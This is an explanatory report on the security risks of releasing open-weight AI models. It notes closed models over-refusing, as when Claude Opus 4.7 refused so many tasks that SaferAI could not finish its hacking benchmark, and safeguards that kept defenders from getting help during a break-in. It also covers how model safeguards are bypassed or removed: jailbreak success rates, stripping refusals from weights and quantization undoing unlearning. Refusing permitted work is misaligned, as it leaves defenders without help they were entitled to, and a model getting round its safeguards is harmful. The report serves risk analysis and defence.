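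Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. A successful defence is very easy to copy, and if it runs on a downloadable model, others can get everything they need to run it. Hugging Face also argues, in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, that open models give ordinary defenders the same class of tools available to attackers, instead of leaving those tools to a few rich organisations. The company hosts open-weight models and has an interest in their reputation, but it did defend itself with one.

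Closed models can also be awkward for defenders, because they may refuse to carry out the attacks needed to test a defence. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark with it. During the PHP emergency, the Internet Archive used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP and used local models to run simulated attacks on the repaired versions. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, did not explain why it used different models for the two tasks, but refusals are a plausible reason.

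Open-weight models also help defenders find flaws to fix. Z.ai says it found 2,436 vulnerabilities with its model GLM-5.3, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Defenders found about four times as many with the closed Mythos Preview, so this benefit does not depend on publishing weights.

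Saxe expects defenders to come out ahead. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so he thinks they have less to gain from AI. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he also describes how criminals could manage teams of hacking agents on models that no company supervises.

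Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. For example, when Dowling wrote about October's worst GitLab flaw, which had been in the software since 2014, GitLab had repaired the servers it runs itself, but every organisation with its own copy still had to install the update.

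## What should developers and governments do before weights are released?

A developer can change, restrict or shut down a model it hosts, but nobody can do this to weights that people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has to judge before publication what risks the weights will pose for years to come. It is safest to assume that anyone who wants to remove a published model's refusals can do so. Testing the worst the model could do, then delaying release long enough for defenders to act on the results, offers more protection than relying on refusals.

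Publishing a model's weights isn't much safer just because the model is too large for home computers at release. Kimi K3 needs about 700 GB of memory even at 2 bits per weight, more than any single consumer machine holds, but an attacker can rent a big enough server on the day of release. Home use may follow without any change to the model if memory prices fall. At Apple's current upgrade price, 700 GB costs about $26,000, but at the March 2025 price it would cost about $6,700. Distillation can also transfer some of the model's abilities to a smaller model that fits on home computers.

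Further training can make published weights more dangerous. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, outsiders needed only further training to turn it into GLM-5.3, though few could have matched the training Z.ai did.

Better defences can reduce the risk from a model after its weights are released. The weights stay the same while software improves, and once a flaw is fixed, the model can exploit it only on computers that don't have the fix yet. Protection against disease improves much more slowly, so if a model does help people make biological weapons, the risk from publishing it is harder to reduce later.

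### Which safeguards survive a download

Z.ai says it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). When someone runs the weights at home, only the training still applies. AISI likewise says that monitoring, classifiers and account bans work for open-weight models only while the developer controls access.

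Safety training often fails even when nobody alters the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state one. A sensible attacker would leave the purpose out. But a model that refused all exploit development would be useless to people who test their own systems.

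CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. Anyone with the weights can also modify the model so that it stops refusing, as the group DeAlignAI did with GLM-5.3 Flash. Some developers try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but compression can bring it back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models kept 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten material at full precision and 83 percent when compressed to 4 bits.

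Safeguards can also run outside the model. The French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web. It could help a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, but someone planning misuse at home would not install it.

### Testing the model that attackers will have

People can modify published weights, so a developer needs to test modified versions before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI also checked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, but that is a weak test on its own, because several small advances can add up to a significant one.

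This kind of testing requires a strong training team, which a small developer may not have. Government institutes could do the testing instead, but so far they have mostly tested models as released. CAISI, for example, left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. That probably made little difference to the model's exploit scores, since it never refused those tasks, but in biology, refusals could hide much of a model's capability.

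Official results also tend to come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out, and that of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, also weeks after release. Kimi K3 was an exception, because UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, before the end-of-month date Moonshot had announced for the weights. Institutes can test a model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it as a hosted service. The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but Moonshot still published the weights.

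Tests should also cover compressed copies, because those are what people run at home. None of the evaluations of GLM-5.3 described earlier tested the hacking ability of compressed copies, although doing so would cost little.

A developer could go further and distil its own model into one that fits on a gaming card, then test the small model before publishing the large one. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its distilled R1 models. If each sample had 5,000 tokens, training a 32B model on them once would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 535 hours, which would cost $1,300 to $2,100 at the rental prices given earlier. Generating the samples and testing the small model would add to this, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training the large model.

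A dangerous student model would be a clear warning that the ability will soon run on ordinary hardware. A harmless one would be weaker evidence that it won't, because somebody else might train a better student later.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Some developers remove dangerous material before training begins, because a model can't reveal a fact it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from sensitive biology papers. The strict version removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took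 less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. (The researchers also used multiple-choice questions, but first removed those that other models could answer without reading the question. In the original test, always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent.)

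The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

| What happens to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains it further on the missing subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Someone trains it further on unrelated, harmless text | Stays ignorant | Soon stops working |
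| Someone gives it a passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Someone combines further training with such a passage | Fails | Fails |

Filtering withstood far more hostile training than earlier safeguards, which typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so a better-funded attacker might have succeeded. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured knowledge, not whether a model could help someone with laboratory work.

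The last row of the table matters most for home use, since a user can both train a downloaded model and connect it to a collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so the model adds less. This is fair for a simple fact, but less convincing when the model also explains a difficult paper or applies it to the user's problem.

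Later evidence is mixed. The 2026 study of protein language models found that further training could fill the gaps that filtering had left. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, but this often increased the models' measured knowledge instead of reducing it. Several large developers had mentioned filtering their data by August 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed and how well the filtering worked, so outsiders couldn't judge how much protection it gave.

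Filtering is much less promising against hacking, because an attacker needs general programming skill more than rare facts. A filter that removed the relevant code would leave a model that programs badly.

### Delaying a release, or holding part of it back

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for them and for verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. The delay was an improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no safety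 framework. Axios reports that the company also admitted it would have no control over how people used or modified the weights once they were public.

Two weeks is long enough to test a model but not to repair much software. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 34 days after the announcement.

If Z.ai alone had waited longer, it could have kept the ability from attackers for at most about ten more weeks, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. This assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at exploits. A delay helps more when the other leading developers also wait, and it helps most for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability.

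Developers could also publish a model without its most dangerous skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the companies' most capable hacking models. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the weights from before any special training in hacking, and offer the specially trained version only as a hosted service.

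Whether this works depends on how closely hacking ability is tied to general programming ability. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's hacking ability emergent, which would make it hard to leave out. But Z.ai also trained the model on hacking tasks, and in Semgrep's test GLM-5.3 found no more flaws than GLM-5.2 despite being far better at writing exploits. So it may be possible to publish a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Such a model would be less useful to defenders, though, because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real.

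Outsiders might add the missing skill themselves. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles and saw little improvement, which suggests that adding the skill is hard. But Z.ai succeeded with GLM-5.2's weights, so it may not be hard for everyone.

Withholding knowledge from a model is more attractive in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive material out of a hosted model's training data and then let trusted users connect the model to a database of that material. This would give researchers the knowledge they need while keeping it out of the weights.

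The last option is to withhold the weights. This works only until someone else publishes a similar model, which took less than five months in the case of Mythos Preview. Withholding achieves very little for a model no better than those already available for download, but it has a real effect for one that is clearly ahead in a dangerous skill, because only a few organisations could produce a replacement. A delay of a few months is more useful in hacking than in biology, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Biology has no comparable repair to finish, so if tests showed that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the developer would have good reason to withhold it indefinitely.

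### Why limits on training compute miss small models

Some laws decide whether a model needs extra scrutiny based on how much computing its training took. This is practical because developers can estimate that amount before training starts, whereas they have to test a model to learn its abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

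The rule of thumb from earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows roughly which models these limits apply to. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. The token counts in the table are assumptions.

| Training | Operations | Share of the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| 27B dense model, 36 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.3, 30 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 72% |
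| Extra training of an existing 32B model on 4 billion tokens from a teacher | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.008% |

A typical home model stays below the European limit even with a very long training run. GLM-5.3 could be above or below it, because its post-training adds an unknown amount to the figure in the table. According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so the limit can't separate the two very well, even though only GLM-5.3 can build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

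Distillation causes the biggest gap. The extra training that turned ordinary 32B models into strong reasoners barely changes their training compute totals. Under the recitals of the AI Act, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts, but a teacher with 40 billion active parameters needs only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to generate 4 billion tokens. The recitals don't mention the computing used to train the teacher, which is far greater. Compression also adds almost nothing to the total.

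Lowering the limit would cover more small models, but most of them would be harmless. A test of specific abilities would be better targeted. The AI Act allows this, since the European Commission can classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

### What the law requires now

None of the main rules in the EU, the US or China forbids a developer to publish the weights of a capable model.

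The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can order a developer to recall a model. A recall would stop the developer from offering the weights but would not remove copies already on private computers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model counts as a new developer only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute, which almost no hobbyists and few criminals would reach.

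The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. The White House has a framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but in the summer it did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them.

California's law is binding, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers above the limit must publish information about their models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Z.ai probably wouldn't have to publish a plan, however capable its model is. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that figure has doubled every year since 2022.

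China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Z.ai's two-week delay seems to have been the company's own choice.

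So the laws leave the decision largely to developers. A Chinese company can publish a model that its own government accepts, and Americans can download it the same day, which limits what any one country's rules can achieve.

### What defenders can do with a head start

The time between the release of a closed model and its open-weight equivalent gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for this purpose on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, and gave selected organisations access to the model. jyn describes a second programme, Daybreak, with the same aim. Both programmes work with companies, foundations and governments, and have since become commercial products.

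The experience of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much early access can help. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation that gets an account but lacks such methods would probably benefit less.

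Finding and fixing flaws isn't enough, because every published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer. Releasing several hundred fixes at once therefore makes people safer only once they install the update. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who update slowly, but GLM-5.3 was able to work from the public code.

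Defenders need a longer head start when updates spread slowly. If half of the machines that still lack a fix get it each month, 6 percent remain exposed after four months and less than 1 percent after seven. If it takes six months for half of them to get the fix, 63 percent remain exposed after four months and 45 percent after seven.

| Time for half of the remaining machines to update | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
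|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

A browser that updates itself gets patched much faster than the first row shows, so four months is plenty of time to fix a flaw that somebody has found. Industrial equipment and neglected servers may take longer than the last row shows. AISI's estimate of four to seven months and the six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* are too short for those systems.

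A head start also helps only if someone looks for flaws and then fixes them. In October, six months after defenders got Mythos Preview, PHP still contained a serious flaw that an audit had reported in 2024. Small open-source projects often have nobody with the time to handle many reports. Z.ai now offers to scan open-source projects with one of its models, but the maintainers still have to check the reports and fix the flaws.

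Developers and governments can get more done in the same number of months. They can give the maintainers of widely used software access to the model first and pay for the repairs. Software makers can publish the corrected code and the finished update at the same time, which would have removed most of the advantage GLM-5.3 had in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. These measures also protect against closed models and human attackers, so they're worth the money even if the forecasts about open weights are wrong.

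### The dispute over restricting open weights

Much of the disagreement is about whether restrictions can work at all. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing government and private systems. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos takes the opposite view, saying the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

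Delaying a release can still help defenders, even though Lawfare is probably right that such models will spread. Mozilla fixed over a year's worth of bugs in one month of early access. Lawfare's argument also depends on being able to secure the targets, so it is a poor guide to biology.

Supporters of open weights have practical reasons that don't depend on whether restrictions work, and AISI lists several of them even though it warns about the risks. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company. The model's developer can't change or withdraw it after people have come to depend on it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

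Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a comparison with the older Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, and both would benefit commercially if such models disappeared.

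Restrictions can hurt defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its June break-in because safeguards had stopped American frontier models from helping. A security researcher also told Axios that limits on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to see what is coming from China. Giving defenders access to less restricted closed models would meet some of these objections, but developers would decide who counts as a defender.

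Most of the benefits to privacy, research and competition don't require a model that can write exploits, or access to the weights in the first week. A three-month delay would do a hospital very little harm, but it would do much more harm to a security team without special access, which may need the model most.
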